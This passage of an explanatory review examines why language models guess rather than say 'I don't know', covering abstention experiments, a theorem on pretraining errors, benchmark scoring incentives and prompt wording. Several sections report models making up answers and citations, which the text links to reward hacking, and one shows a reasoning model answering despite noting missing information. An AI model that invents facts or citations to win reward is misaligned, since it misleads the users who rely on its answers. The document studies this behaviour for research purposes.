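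The earlier confidence figures predicted which questions GPT-4o would decline. When its confidence was 10 percentage points higher, GPT-4o was about 12 points less likely to abstain, and it was equally likely to answer or abstain at about 77% confidence. Confidence had roughly ten times the effect of question difficulty, which the researchers measured as GPT-4o's accuracy over 20 attempts with the options in different orders. The topic and wording of the question, and how easily a search system could find relevant text, also had little effect.

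GPT-4o did not use its confidence well, however. When it had the option to abstain, it withheld 229 wrong answers but also 337 right ones, and its accuracy on the questions it still answered rose only from 63.7% to 69.1%. Its token-probability confidence had an AUROC of 0.90, so declining the 566 questions with the lowest confidence should have raised its accuracy on the rest to well above 80%. Confidence predicted abstention better than the other predictors tested, but it left much of the model's behaviour unexplained.

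A correlation between confidence and abstention doesn't show that one causes the other, so the researchers also steered Gemma 3 27B, whose activations they could change. They chose 50 questions the model had answered correctly: 25 in which it strongly preferred its answer to abstaining, and 25 in which the preference was weak. They used the difference between the two groups' average activations as a direction for high confidence. They then added or subtracted this direction on 500 other questions, at up to 6% of the size of the existing activations. This was a much gentler intervention than those in Gemma 2.

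Without steering, Gemma abstained on 28.2% of the questions. In the layers where steering worked best, it abstained on 66.5% at the strongest low-confidence setting and on 7.0% at the strongest high-confidence setting. Accuracy on the questions it answered differed little between these two settings (59.2% and 53.7%), so the extra abstentions removed right answers almost as often as wrong ones.

The researchers estimate that about 67% of the effect came from a shift of probability between the abstention option and the real answers, and about 26% from a change in how much confidence the model required before answering. This is good evidence that something in the activations controls abstention, but less clear evidence that it is confidence in the answer. The 25 low-confidence questions were by construction ones where the model was already closer to abstaining, so the direction could partly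 represent an inclination to abstain, like the directions that Itai and colleagues found.

### Abstaining below a stated threshold

In the last experiment, Kumaran and colleagues told the models to rate their confidence silently from 0 to 100, answer if the rating was above a stated threshold, and otherwise choose the fifth option. They varied the threshold from 0% to 100% in steps of ten.

GPT-4o abstained more as the threshold rose, and its remaining answers became more accurate. Its earlier confidence and the stated threshold had about equal influence. But it was far more cautious than the instruction required. The fitted rule for the threshold at which it would abstain half of the time is roughly:

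threshold = 1.8 × confidence − 97.6

| Measured confidence | Threshold at which GPT-4o abstained half of the time | Threshold if it had followed the instruction exactly |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 10% | 60% |
| 80% | 46% | 80% |
| 100% | 82% | 100% |

The change from answering to abstaining was also gradual. The fitted model predicts that GPT-4o, at 80% confidence, would abstain about a fifth of the time with a threshold of only 3% and still answer about a fifth of the time with a threshold of 89%. Some of this mismatch may come from the measurement, because the table uses corrected token probabilities, which may differ from GPT-4o's silent rating of the same answer.

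Results differed in other models. A one-point rise in confidence offset a rise in the threshold of 1.8 points in GPT-4o, 1.49 in Qwen 80B, 1.05 in DeepSeek 671B and 0.66 in Gemma 3 27B. At first, Gemma abstained on fewer than 5% of questions at every threshold below 80%. The researchers had another model write 20 paraphrases of the prompt and used the one that made Gemma abstain every time at a threshold of 100%. They also left Llama 3.1 70B out of the analysis because it had abstained on only 4% of questions when free to choose. The findings therefore describe models that can be prompted to abstain, in some cases only with particular wording.

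In all four models, stated confidence helped predict abstention even after the researchers controlled for token probabilities, but it was worse than token probabilities at separating right answers from wrong ones. The two measures were only moderately correlated, at about 0.3 to 0.4. When a model abstains, it may therefore be using a self-assessment that its token probabilities don't fully capture and that isn't especially accurate.

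### How much can a probe read?

If a model has information about its own ignorance but does not act on it, a probe should be able to recover some of that information. This works well for unanswerable questions. A small classifier that read the contribution of each component in the commit-abstain circuit separately made the right decision 81.4% of the time, compared with 69.2% for the sign of the margin. Some information is therefore lost when the network adds the contributions together. The LessWrong post *abstention geometry knowledge and behaviour are dissociable* reports a similar gap in Llama 3.1 8B, which represents whether a question has an answer separately from its tendency to abstain.

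Predicting whether the model will answer an answerable question correctly is harder. An, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Purging the Gray Zone*, trained probes on the activations of Llama 3 8B and Qwen3-8B at the end of a trivia question. Each probe multiplies the activations by weights and adds up the results. A positive total predicts a right answer, a negative total predicts a wrong one, and a total near zero is inconclusive. Totals far from zero separated right answers from wrong ones cleanly, but the two overlapped in a large "gray zone" near zero.

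Part of the overlap comes from the labels. The researchers counted a question as known if the grader marked the model's answer correct. This includes lucky guesses, which a probe can't be expected to predict, and leaves out right answers that the grader missed because of their format. But some of the overlap may be real, because a model that recalls a fact on only some attempts has no fixed state of knowing or not knowing it.

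Other results on answerable questions are also modest. Ferrando and colleagues found a single feature in a 2-billion-parameter Gemma chat model that predicted errors with an AUROC of 0.73 on questions the model had not declined. The same feature was active on news reports in which a cause was still under investigation or a person's condition was undisclosed, so it seems to represent missing information in general. In Gemma 3 27B, a probe on the activations just before the answer predicted correctness on multiple-choice questions with an AUROC of only 0.59, slightly worse than the 0.62 from token probabilities. The probe added no information about correctness that helped explain when the model abstained. There was little sign on these questions that the model had knowledge it was failing to use.

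The results for unanswerable questions may therefore be weak evidence about ordinary factual errors. A model can recognise from the wording alone that a question about the winner of an election in 2040 is unanswerable, and an invented name is unfamiliar to every model. But "Which station first broadcast *To Serve and Protect*?" is worded like thousands of questions that the model can answer, and the programme's name may be familiar. A model could detect every unanswerable question and every invented name and still confidently name the wrong station.

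It is also unclear how far these mechanisms carry over to current frontier models. These studies examined activations only in Claude 3.5 Haiku and in open models with 2 to 35 billion parameters, and outside researchers can't inspect the strongest closed models in the same way. Post-training could have considerably changed the balance between answering and declining since then. Gemini 3 Pro Preview and Gemini 4 Carbon presumably differ in that balance, but one can't tell from their benchmark results whether Google changed the signals inside the model or only how readily the model acts on them.

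## Why do models guess instead of saying they do not know?

Models guess partly because pretraining teaches them to predict text, which leads them to produce plausible statements even about facts they have never seen. Post-training could correct this, but most benchmarks give full marks for a lucky guess and none for "I don't know", so a developer who wants high scores has little reason to train a model to abstain.

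Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) give the best-known version of this argument in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*. They asked DeepSeek-V3, a large open model, for Adam Tauman Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all of them wrong, since his birthday is in autumn.

### Why pretraining produces errors

Models repeat some of the errors in their training text. But Kalai and colleagues prove that a newly pretrained model would make errors even if everything in its training text were true. A model could avoid errors by answering "I don't know" to everything or by only reciting its training text. Such a model would not achieve the aim of pretraining, which is to match the probabilities of different statements in the kind of text the model learns from.

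The proof links generating true statements to recognising them. It turns the language model into a classifier in three steps:

1. Make a test in which half the items are valid statements, drawn as often as they occur in that kind of text, and half are errors drawn at random from all the plausible ones.
2. Look up the probability that the model gives to each statement.
3. Classify a statement as valid if its probability is above 1 ÷ (number of possible errors), and as invalid otherwise.

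The model's error rate when it generates text then has a lower limit:

error rate ≥ 2 × misclassification rate − (valid statements ÷ possible errors) − δ

Here δ is a calibration error, the gap between the total probability the model gives to the statements above the threshold and how often those statements really occur.

The factor of 2 arises because the test is half errors and half valid statements. If the classifier accepts an error, the model must generate that error with a probability of more than 1 ÷ (number of possible errors), while the error's probability in the test is only half that threshold. The same doubling occurs if the classifier rejects valid statements that make up 30% of real text, which is 15% of the test. If δ is zero, the model also puts 30% of its probability below the threshold. The valid statements there can take up very little of this, because there are few of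 them and each has a tiny probability, so nearly all of the 30% goes to errors.

Suppose many people appear equally often in the text, always with their birthdays. Each person has one true date and 364 false ones, so the formula's second term is 1/364, or about 0.3%. A model that hasn't learned a person's birthday spreads its probability evenly over all 365 dates.

| Birthdays the model knows | Misclassification rate | Lower limit on errors | Actual error rate |
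|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 99.7% | 99.7% |
| Half | 25% | 49.7% | 49.9% |
| All | 0% | 0% | 0% |

In the first row, every date has a probability just below the threshold, so the classifier rejects every statement and is wrong about all the valid ones.

Pretraining tends to make δ small. If the model gave too little probability to the statements above the threshold, raising that probability would improve its predictions, so training tends to raise it. A model that always answers "I don't know" is not subject to the limit, because it gives all its probability to a reply that is rare in real text, which makes its δ large. The result therefore applies to models straight after pretraining. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, a talk about the paper, co-author Vempala points out that post-training could in principle reduce these errors to zero.

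The theorem also explains why models rarely misspell words but often get dates wrong. Spelling follows patterns that a model can learn. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) illustrates the difference with photos of pets. A program can learn to distinguish cats from dogs, but it can't learn to work out a pet's birthday from its photo, however many examples it sees.

A model can also fail on a task with a clear pattern if it represents the problem badly. In ten attempts, DeepSeek-V3 counted two or three Ds in "DEEPSEEK", probably because it processes text in chunks such as "EEP" rather than single letters. DeepSeek-R1, which reasons before answering, spelled the word out and counted one.

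### Facts that appear only once

We can estimate how many facts a model has never seen from the facts that appear exactly once in its training text. Suppose 20% of the birthday mentions in a large collection of text are about people whose birthdays appear in it only once. Then about 20% of further mentions from the same sources will be about people whose birthdays aren't in the collection. This estimate goes back to the mathematician Alan Turing.

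A pretrained model can only guess those missing birthdays, and 364 of every 365 guesses will be wrong, so it should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. The errors are mainly about people absent from its training data, as were the overconfident predictions that Zucchet and colleagues saw in their small model. They need not be about the people mentioned once, because the pretrained model may have memorised those birthdays.

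The exact bound subtracts several corrections, which matter unless the collection is very large. With δ at zero, the guaranteed minimum error rate is about 18% for 100 million birthday mentions but only about 8% for one million. Kalai and colleagues also prove that a calibrated model can keep its error rate to roughly 20%, so the bound can't be much higher.

The bound assumes that the facts are random and unrelated, and that users ask about each subject in proportion to how often it appears in the training text. A user who asks mainly about obscure people should expect more errors.

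The theorem also doesn't explain fake references, one of the most notorious types of invention. When Kalai and colleagues asked three chatbots for the title of Kalai's dissertation, each gave a different wrong title and a wrong year. Yet publications are usually listed in many places, including reading lists and authors' web pages, so few should be facts that appear only once. A revised version of the paper, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), suggests that neural networks may be a worse way to store titles than a database. That is plausible, but it doesn't follow from the theorem.

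### Why guessing survives post-training

Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an abstention. A guess with probability *p* of being right earns *p* points on average, so it has a higher expected score than abstaining whenever *p* is above zero. A model that guesses 1,000 unknown birthdays earns about three points and makes about 997 false statements, yet it ranks above a model that abstains on all of them.

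OpenAI illustrates the problem with two of its models on SimpleQA. GPT-5-thinking-mini answered 22% of the questions correctly and 26% incorrectly, and abstained on 52%. The older o4-mini answered 24% correctly and 75% incorrectly, and abstained on 1%. By accuracy alone, o4-mini is slightly better, although it gave nearly three times as many wrong answers. Deducting 0.05 points for each wrong answer would reverse the ranking.

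To find out how common this kind of scoring is, Kalai and colleagues examined ten influential benchmarks in mid-2025. The ten were SWE-bench, Humanity's Last Exam and benchmarks from two general leaderboards, HELM Capabilities and the Open LLM Leaderboard.

| Benchmarks | What they test | Credit for "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA, MMLU-Pro, Humanity's Last Exam | Academic and expert questions | None |
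| Omni-MATH, MATH (hardest level) | Mathematics | None |
| BBH, MuSR | Reasoning | None |
| IFEval | Following instructions | None |
| SWE-bench | Fixing software | None |
| WildBench | Replies to real users | Some |

Even WildBench may favour guessing. On its ten-point scale, a reply that doesn't help the user scores 3 or 4, which could include "I don't know", while a fair reply with factual errors scores 5 or 6. Many of the benchmarks also use a language model to grade answers, and these graders sometimes accept wrong ones, which rewards guessing further.

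The survey shows that the incentive to guess is widespread, but only the benchmark in the first row tests much factual knowledge. A model that learns to attempt every software problem won't necessarily make up facts such as birthdays, although it may.

Humanity's Last Exam reports calibration error, but this measure doesn't directly discourage wrong answers. Kalai and colleagues point out that a model that answered every question wrongly and gave each answer 0% confidence would have a calibration error of zero.

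The problem will persist even in better models, because some questions have no answer that a model could find. More knowledge can also make abstaining harder. In OpenAI's example, a small model that knows no Māori can decline every question in the language, whereas a model that knows some has to judge whether it can answer each one.

The strongest evidence that accuracy scores discourage caution comes from an experiment in the 2026 version. Kalai and colleagues had four models answer each SimpleQA question twice. The same model then compared the two answers, kept the first if they agreed, and abstained if they didn't. The figures per 100 questions are as follows, with the wrong answers worked out from the published scores:

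| Model | Right: normally | Right: with the check | Wrong: normally | Wrong: with the check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71 | 61 | 28 | 9 |
| GPT-5 | 49 | 42 | 44 | 14 |
| Grok 4 | 49 | 36 | 47 | 15 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37 | 34 | 30 | 20 |

With the check, GPT-5 gave 30 fewer wrong answers and only 7 fewer right ones. A developer judged on accuracy would still have a reason to reject the check, because it lowered accuracy for all four models.

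### A penalty that makes abstaining worthwhile

The obvious remedy is to deduct points for wrong answers, as some school examinations do. Kalai and colleagues propose choosing a confidence threshold *t* and setting the scores to match it:

- a right answer earns 1 point
- "I don't know" earns 0
- a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t) points

A model whose answer has probability *p* of being right can then expect to score:

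p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

Answering beats abstaining when the expected score, p − (1 − p)t/(1 − t), is above zero. Multiplying by 1 − t gives p(1 − t) > (1 − p)t, which simplifies to p > t. The model should therefore answer only when its chance of being right, p, is above the threshold, t.

| Threshold | Cost of a wrong answer | Expected score at 60% | At 80% | At 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.9 |
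| 0.75 | 3 | −0.6 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −3.0 | −1.0 | 0.5 |

(The 2025 version gives the penalty for a threshold of 0.75 as 2, which is a mistake. A penalty of 2 would put the threshold at two-thirds. The 2026 version uses 3.)

By this rule, answering raises the expected net score in AA-Omniscience whenever the chance of being right is above 50%. Jackson and colleagues suggest halving the penalty for wrong answers, which would lower the threshold to about 33%.

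Penalties of this kind are an old idea. The new proposal from Kalai and colleagues is to state the penalty in the question, and to do so in established benchmarks as well as specialist tests of hallucination. If the penalty is hidden, a developer has to choose one level of caution for the model, and the best level depends on the test. If the penalty is stated, a single model can guess when errors carry no penalty and abstain when the penalty is high. In the 2026 experiments, models abstained more as the stated penalty rose, but not enough at the higher penalties.

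### Other ways that training encourages guessing

Benchmarks affect a model only indirectly, by influencing what developers choose to build and release. Post-training changes the model itself, and several common methods can make it less likely to say it is unsure.

One reason is training on human preferences. Raters compare pairs of replies, and developers train a reward model to predict the raters' choices. The chat model then learns to produce replies that the reward model scores highly. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) examined several sets of ratings and found hedges such as "I think" in 5.02% of rejected replies and 4.47% of preferred ones. Expressions of certainty were also slightly more common in rejected replies, so the raters seemed to dislike hedging without favouring added confidence.

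A reward model trained on these ratings amplified the small difference in them, giving plain statements an average score of 4.03, expressions of certainty 0.82, and hedges −1.86. Among the GPT-3 and Llama 2 models in the study, base models hedged more often than they expressed certainty, while those trained on human preferences did the reverse.

Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, found that the bias persisted in all five reward models they tested, including the leader on a major benchmark at the time. They added "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" to the start of some right and wrong answers. All five models scored a wrong answer higher without the hedge than with it. Hedging the right answer also reduced how often they scored it above a wrong one, by 22.6% on average. These studies tested hedges, so they are less direct evidence about "I don't know", which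 gives the rater no answer.

Naboulsi (2026), in *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, studied fabricated citations, a more damaging kind of guess. Twelve open models from different stages of training answered 900 questions about law, science and medicine. Post-training raised the rate of fabricated citations from 4.8% to 56.7%. Asking for citations increased fabrication sharply in the post-trained models but not in the base models, and the effect was 47.8 percentage points larger after post-training.

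Models may invent citations because the reward favors them, since a rater who doesn't check references will be impressed by invented ones. Or they may simply have learned to follow instructions, including requests for citations they couldn't supply. Naboulsi predicted that post-training would increase fabrication most where real citations were hardest to produce, but it didn't, which weakens the first explanation. Only an experiment that changes the reward during training could separate the two.

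Training a model on facts it doesn't know may also teach it to guess. The example answers state these facts confidently, so the model may learn to answer whether or not its weights contain the information. The evidence for this is mixed. In a 2024 study by Gekhman and colleagues, cited by Kalai and colleagues, training on new information at first reduced hallucinations and only later increased them. The later increase fits the explanation, as does the drop in self-judgement that Fu and colleagues saw after similar training.

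The last method is reinforcement learning that rewards only correct answers, which laboratories use for tasks whose answers a program can check. If a model abstains nine times and guesses correctly once, only the guess earns a reward, so training makes guessing more likely. *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) describes this as a special case of a reward that gives 1 for a right answer, 0 for an abstention and −λ for a wrong answer. Under this reward, the model should abstain when its confidence is below λ/(1 + λ), which is the same rule as for the benchmarks, with λ as the penalty. When only correct answers are rewarded, λ is zero, so the threshold is zero and the model should always answer. The paper also reports training models with a positive λ, so developers can change this incentive without waiting for benchmarks to change.

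### Objections

In *Incentives or Ontology?*, Ackermann and Emanuilov (2025) argue that the main problem is the transformer, the type of neural network behind most language models, rather than incentives. They say a transformer has to continue the text and cannot detect that it lacks a fact, so rewarding it for abstaining would only teach it another pattern of words. They propose an external system that checks each claim against a structured body of facts and blocks those that fail.

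A model that predicts continuations can still learn when to say "I don't know", because that is a continuation too. The steering experiments on Gemma and Claude found internal features that respond to unfamiliar names and affect whether the model declines to answer. If these features help the model abstain on the right questions, it hardly matters whether they amount to knowledge of its own ignorance.

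Ackermann and Emanuilov have a stronger case if their claim is only that incentives can't eliminate errors. A model that can't fully separate its right answers from its wrong ones has to withhold some right answers to avoid giving wrong ones, however the test is scored. An external checker can do better where it has the relevant facts, but the system is then no longer answering from memory alone.

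Another worry is that people won't put up with a model that keeps saying it doesn't know. Kalai and colleagues don't test this. They reply, in effect, that the right amount of caution depends on the stakes, so they want the threshold stated. They concede that real users rarely state one.

Some evidence suggests that people can make good use of a model's doubt when the model expresses it accurately. In *Relying on the Unreliable*, participants decided whether to trust an AI agent's answers about the capitals of little-known countries. When the agent hedged only its wrong answers, they learned within about 20 rounds to trust nearly all the confident answers and almost none of the hedged ones. They also trusted plain statements about 90% of the time, so a model that never hedges will seem certain.

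People may reject a correct answer because the model hedged it. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) found that hedging every wrong reply and no right ones reduced participants' acceptance of the wrong replies from 59% to 34%, with little effect on the right ones. When the hedges came from the model's own uncertainty, 69% of them fell on wrong replies. Acceptance of the right replies it hedged fell from 87% to 49%, although the differences in this part of the study weren't statistically significant overall. The study doesn't show whether people would abandon a chatbot that often abstained for one that always answered.

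The theory also treats every reply as valid or invalid, with abstention as the only other option. This works for a date but not for a biography, because one false detail makes the whole text an error. A biography with 20 independent claims, each 95% likely to be right, has about a 64% chance of counting as an error. Kalai and colleagues accept that this is a simplification and that a model can also express doubt in other ways, such as leaving out a doubtful detail or asking what the user means. They suggest that a model should give the most useful reply it is confident enough to give. For example, a model unsure of Kalai's exact birthday might still be able to say it is in autumn.

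The hardest objection to answer is that new scoring rules may not change how models behave. Kalai and colleagues argue that developers use benchmark scores to choose data and methods as well as finished models. That is probably true, but the experiment with repeated answers shows only which method would score better, not what a laboratory would do. OpenAI made GPT-5-thinking-mini far more cautious than o4-mini before the paper appeared, when the main benchmarks still rewarded guessing.

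Results on AA-Omniscience, which does penalise wrong answers, are mixed. Google's models became far more cautious within a year of the benchmark's launch, but Anthropic's models raised their net scores by answering more questions correctly, even as their hallucination rates rose. A laboratory can therefore improve its score under such a penalty by adding knowledge as well as by making its models more cautious.

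## What does an instruction not to speculate change?

An instruction such as "if you don't know, say so" can make a model abstain far more often, but it is less effective at making the model abstain on the right questions. The wording can also matter more than how much confidence the instruction requires. In Moon's *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (2026), a line limiting replies to an answer or "I abstain" raised the average abstention rate of 12 versions of four small open models from 20% to 91%. Raising the required probability of being right from 50% to 90% then changed the rate by less than one percentage point.

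### What the instructions say

In October 2026, Zhang and colleagues published two prompts for closed-book questions. Both include instructions to answer "based on factual information in your own knowledge" and to give only a single name or phrase. Only one adds that the model should answer "I don't know" if it is uncertain or doesn't know. The phrase about the model's own knowledge is in both prompts, so it can't explain a difference in abstention between them. It is also redundant in a closed-book test, where the model has no other source.

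*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) uses a much longer system prompt, like those that companies deploy. The prompt instructs the model to say "I don't know" rather than guess when there is too little evidence for a definite answer, and to ask for clarification when a question is unclear or rests on a false assumption. It also tells every model that its knowledge cutoff is December 2023, whatever the real date.

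Anthropic gives Claude Fable 5.1 a similar instruction. Kalai and colleagues summarise OpenAI's guidance as ranking a correct answer first, no answer second and a wrong answer last. This ranking doesn't specify how sure a model should be before it answers.

Kalai and colleagues fill that gap by stating a confidence threshold in the question, but they changed the wording between versions of their paper. In 2025, they told the model to answer only if it was more than 75% confident, because mistakes would lose points and "I don't know" would score zero. In their main wording from 2026, they told it to abstain if its probability of being correct was below 75%, and added that abstaining would earn 75% of the credit for a right answer. The model should make the same decisions under both rules, but the later one no longer includes a phrase for abstaining, which matters for small models.

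### Answering less or choosing better

An abstention instruction can reduce wrong answers just by making the model answer fewer questions. Suppose a model that answers 100 questions gets 60 right and 40 wrong. An operator adds an instruction, and the model now abstains on half of them:

| | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Risk | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No instruction | 60 | 40 | 0 | 40% | 100% |
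| Abstains at random | 30 | 20 | 50 | 40% | 29% |
| Abstains mostly where it would be wrong | 45 | 5 | 50 | 10% | 9% |

When the model abstains at random, it gives half as many wrong answers but also half as many right ones. Each answer it does give still has a 40% chance of being wrong. Yet the hallucination rate, as AA-Omniscience defines it, falls from 100% to 29%. Zhang and colleagues likewise point out that withholding answers at random lowers a hallucination rate without improving any decision.

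To tell the two effects apart, we need to know what the model would have said if it had not abstained. Zong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *I-CALM*, find out by asking twice. The model first answers or abstains, and if it abstains, a second request makes it give its best guess. They then calculate:

selection score = share of wrong answers withheld − share of right answers withheld

The score is 0 for a model that abstains at random and 1 for a model that withholds all its wrong answers and none of its right ones. In the last row of the invented example, the model withheld 35 of 40 wrong answers and 15 of 60 right ones, so it scores 0.875 − 0.25, or about 0.63.

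Zong and colleagues tested three models on PopQA. One prompt was just an instruction to say "I don't know" when uncertain. Their own prompt, I-CALM, combines a request for a stated confidence, five principles such as not making assumptions without evidence, and a set of payoffs: 1 point for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0.4 for abstaining. The expected score for answering is 2*p* − 1, where *p* is the probability of being right, so the model should answer only when *p* is above 70%.

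The table below shows the results for GPT-5 mini, converted from the published rates. The last row shows what happens if software withholds the answers with the lowest stated confidence until the same number remain as under I-CALM.

| Per 100 questions | Right | Wrong | Withheld, guess wrong | Withheld, guess right | Risk | Selection score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No instruction | 45 | 52 | 3 | 0 | 53% | 0.04 |
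| "I don't know" instruction | 23 | 6 | 45 | 26 | 22% | 0.35 |
| I-CALM | 36 | 20 | 35 | 9 | 36% | 0.44 |
| Cut-off on stated confidence | 38 | 18 | 35 | 8 | 32% | 0.48 |

(Rounding makes the last row add up to 99.)

The simple instruction did improve GPT-5 mini's choices about when to answer. The model withheld 88% of the answers it would have gotten wrong, and the risk fell by more than half, but it also withheld 53% of the answers it would have gotten right. With I-CALM, it kept many more of its right answers but gave three times as many wrong ones as with the simple instruction. It was also right on only 64% of the questions it answered. If it had judged its chances accurately and followed the payoffs, that figure would have been above 70%.

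The same instruction had very different effects on the other models. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite still answered 70% of the questions. It withheld 47% of the answers it would have got wrong and 16% of those it would have got right. Llama 3 8B answered only two questions in a thousand, too few to be useful. Averaged over the three models, I-CALM's selection score was 28.7% better than the best alternative's at the same coverage, although for GPT-5 mini the cut-off on stated confidence scored slightly better. The reward for abstaining was the most influential part of the prompt. Asking for confidence kept the models from abstaining indiscriminately.

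### Questions that nobody should answer

Instructions to abstain seem to work better when the question itself is flawed. AbstentionBench combines 20 datasets containing more than 35,000 questions that a model should not answer directly. Some have no known answer, such as who will host the 2050 Olympics. Others rest on a false premise, depend on opinion, concern recent events, or leave out essential information. One question with a false premise asks when George Orwell wrote *The Adventures of Tom Sawyer*, and the small open model OLMo 7B replied that he began it in 1938.

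Kirichenko and colleagues count a request for clarification or a corrected premise as an abstention, so they measure much more than whether a model says it lacks a fact. Qwen2.5 32B, the best of the 20 models they tested, abstained on 71% of the questions where it should have, averaged across the datasets. The rate was 69% for GPT-4o and 66% for OpenAI's thinking model o1. Size made almost no difference. Llama 3.1 scored 66% with 8 billion parameters and 68% with 405 billion.

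The long system prompt made both ordinary and thinking models abstain more on these questions. It didn't significantly reduce precision, the share of abstentions that were appropriate, so the models did not start declining large numbers of answerable questions. The "I don't know" instruction did worse on PopQA, probably because the wording of a question often shows that it is vague or has a false premise, but nothing in a question about *To Serve and Protect* shows whether the model remembers the station. AbstentionBench would count "I don't know" as a mistake on that question even if the model didn't remember the station, because the question has an answer.

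The prompt covers many situations, so the result doesn't show which of its lines helped. The grading is also imperfect. A small Llama model judged whether each reply was an abstention and agreed with human labels 88% of the time, but the grader's prompt included whether the tested model was supposed to abstain, which could have biased the grading.

Training models to reason had the opposite effect to the system prompt. Kirichenko and colleagues compared two open thinking models with the ordinary models they were built from:

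| | Accuracy, before → after reasoning training | Appropriate abstention, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B → DeepSeek R1 Distill | 78% → 81% | 66% → 46% |
| Qwen2.5 32B → s1.1 | 75% → 80% | 71% → 43% |

Both became slightly more accurate, but their performance at abstaining fell by an average of 24 percentage points. It fell even in mathematics and science, the subjects that such training focuses on.

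The problem often came up in the models' reasoning. For example, s1.1 was asked how fast the top of a ladder was sliding down a wall, but the question omitted both the ladder's length and any speed. Its reasoning included several statements that information was missing. It then tried lengths of 5 and 6 metres, worked backwards from the multiple-choice options, and answered 6√2 metres per second. Letting s1.1 reason for longer improved its accuracy but generally made it worse at abstaining.

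Kirichenko and colleagues suspect that rewarding models for correct answers teaches them to give definite answers. That fits the effect of accuracy-only rewards described in the previous section, but the evidence comes from two open models of early 2025. Current thinking models don't necessarily behave this way. For example, Gemini 4 Carbon abstains on most of the AA-Omniscience questions it can't answer.

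### Small changes in wording

Moon tested small open models on 500 factual questions, half from TriviaQA and half from PopQA, changing only the text around each question. The models were OLMo 2 7B, OLMo 3 7B, Tulu 3 8B and SmolLM3 3B, each at three stages of post-training. The table gives the abstention rate averaged over these 12 versions.

| Text added to the question | Abstained |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 4% |
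| If you don't know, say "I don't know" | 55% |
| Reply with only your answer or "I abstain" | 54% |
| Abstain below 75%; abstaining earns 75% credit | 20% |
| The same rule, and keep the reply to a few words | 9% |
| Answer only if more than 75% sure; otherwise abstain | 10% |
| Answer only if more than 75% confident; mistakes cost 3 points and "I don't know" scores 0 | 24% |
| If below 75%, reply "I don't know", which earns 0.75 points | 35% |
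| Abstain below 75%, and reply with only your answer or "I abstain" | 91% |

The prompts in the last six rows all include the same threshold, yet abstention ranges from 9% to 91%. It was generally higher when the prompt included a phrase for abstaining. The "I abstain" line both names a reply and forbids any other kind, and Moon's design can't fully separate the two effects. But the named phrase is the more likely cause, because a request for brevity on its own lowered abstention, while plain permission to say "I don't know" raised it.

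Even counting abstentions is difficult. Under the bare 75% rule, many replies that the grading model counted as abstentions did not say so in their first sentence. This was true of nearly all the abstentions from OLMo 2, Tulu 3 and SmolLM3, so searching the start of their replies for phrases like "I don't know" would have found almost none.

### Does a stated threshold work?

A model that follows a stated threshold should abstain more as the threshold rises. According to Moon, this requires three things:

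- Abstaining must be an available reply.
- The model must compare the threshold with a probability of being correct.
- It must have a usable estimate of that probability for its own answer, and use it.

An instruction that gives the model a phrase for abstaining meets only the first requirement. It can still make the model abstain often, which an evaluator might mistake for the model following the threshold.

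In Moon's 12 versions, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 with the "I abstain" line in place lowered average abstention by only 0.8 points. Abstention was already at 93%, so it had little room to rise. But without the line, when abstention was only 24%, the same change lowered it by 5.5 points. In eight other open models of 7 to 32 billion parameters, raising the threshold with the line in place shifted abstention by between −0.6 and +4.8 points, although several were abstaining on only 38% to 66% of questions.

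Individual decisions were sometimes inconsistent. If a model follows the rule and its confidence in an answer stays at 60%, it will answer at a threshold of 0.5 and abstain at 0.9, never the reverse. Without the "I abstain" line, the 12 versions made at least one such reversal on an average of 13.5% of questions, and the worst version did so on 40%. However, the threshold might have changed the model's confidence, or some of the reversals might have been noise.

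With the instruction not to speculate, reversals were rare, and the models' behaviour was mostly consistent with very low confidence in their answers. The released version of OLMo 3, for instance, behaved as if 483 of its 500 answers had less than a 50% chance of being right, and 32% of those 483 were right. One could say that the model followed the threshold but had poor self-knowledge, though the effect for a user is the same as if it had ignored the threshold.

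To check the second requirement separately, Moon told the models how likely their answers were to be correct. Each prompt showed a question and the model's own earlier answer, stated the probability that the answer was correct, and repeated the threshold rule. The model then had to give the answer or abstain. If the stated probability was 70%, it should give the answer when the threshold was 0.5 and abstain when it was 0.9. If the stated probability was 95%, it should give the answer at both thresholds.

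Moon's measure is based on how much the probability of answering falls when the threshold rises from 0.5 to 0.9. It takes the average fall where the rule requires a change (stated probabilities of 60% to 85%) and subtracts the average fall where it doesn't (20%, 40% and 95%). A model that follows the rule exactly scores 1, and one that ignores the threshold scores 0. The 12 versions averaged 0.037.

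Difficulty with arithmetic doesn't fully explain the failure. When Moon removed the question and answer and left only the numbers, the average rose to 0.182, and the three Tulu 3 versions scored 0.30 to 0.51. Tulu 3 and SmolLM3 seem to have weighted their own assessment of the answer about as heavily as the stated probability, which makes their results harder to interpret. OLMo 3 relied heavily on the stated probability but still hardly responded to the threshold.

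Two larger models, Qwen3-14B and Phi-4, applied the rule much better when the prompt gave them the probability, scoring 0.46 and 0.31. But on ordinary questions, where they had to rely on their own uncertainty, raising the threshold changed their abstention rate by only about 3 points.

It is harder to establish whether the models declined the right questions. Without the "I abstain" line, they withheld somewhat more correct answers on average than a cut-off on their own P(True) would have at the same coverage. This result varied between models and depended on how Moon graded the replies and handled answers that changed from one prompt to the next.

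Moon also tried training OLMo 3 to follow thresholds of 0.5 and 0.9. It then answered 31% of questions at 0.5 but only 17% at 0.3, although it should have answered more at the lower threshold, which it had not seen in training. At 0.75, it answered 1%, but adding "Keep your reply to a few words" raised that to more than 93%. A version trained on four thresholds did answer fewer questions as the threshold rose, but the same line removed its caution too.

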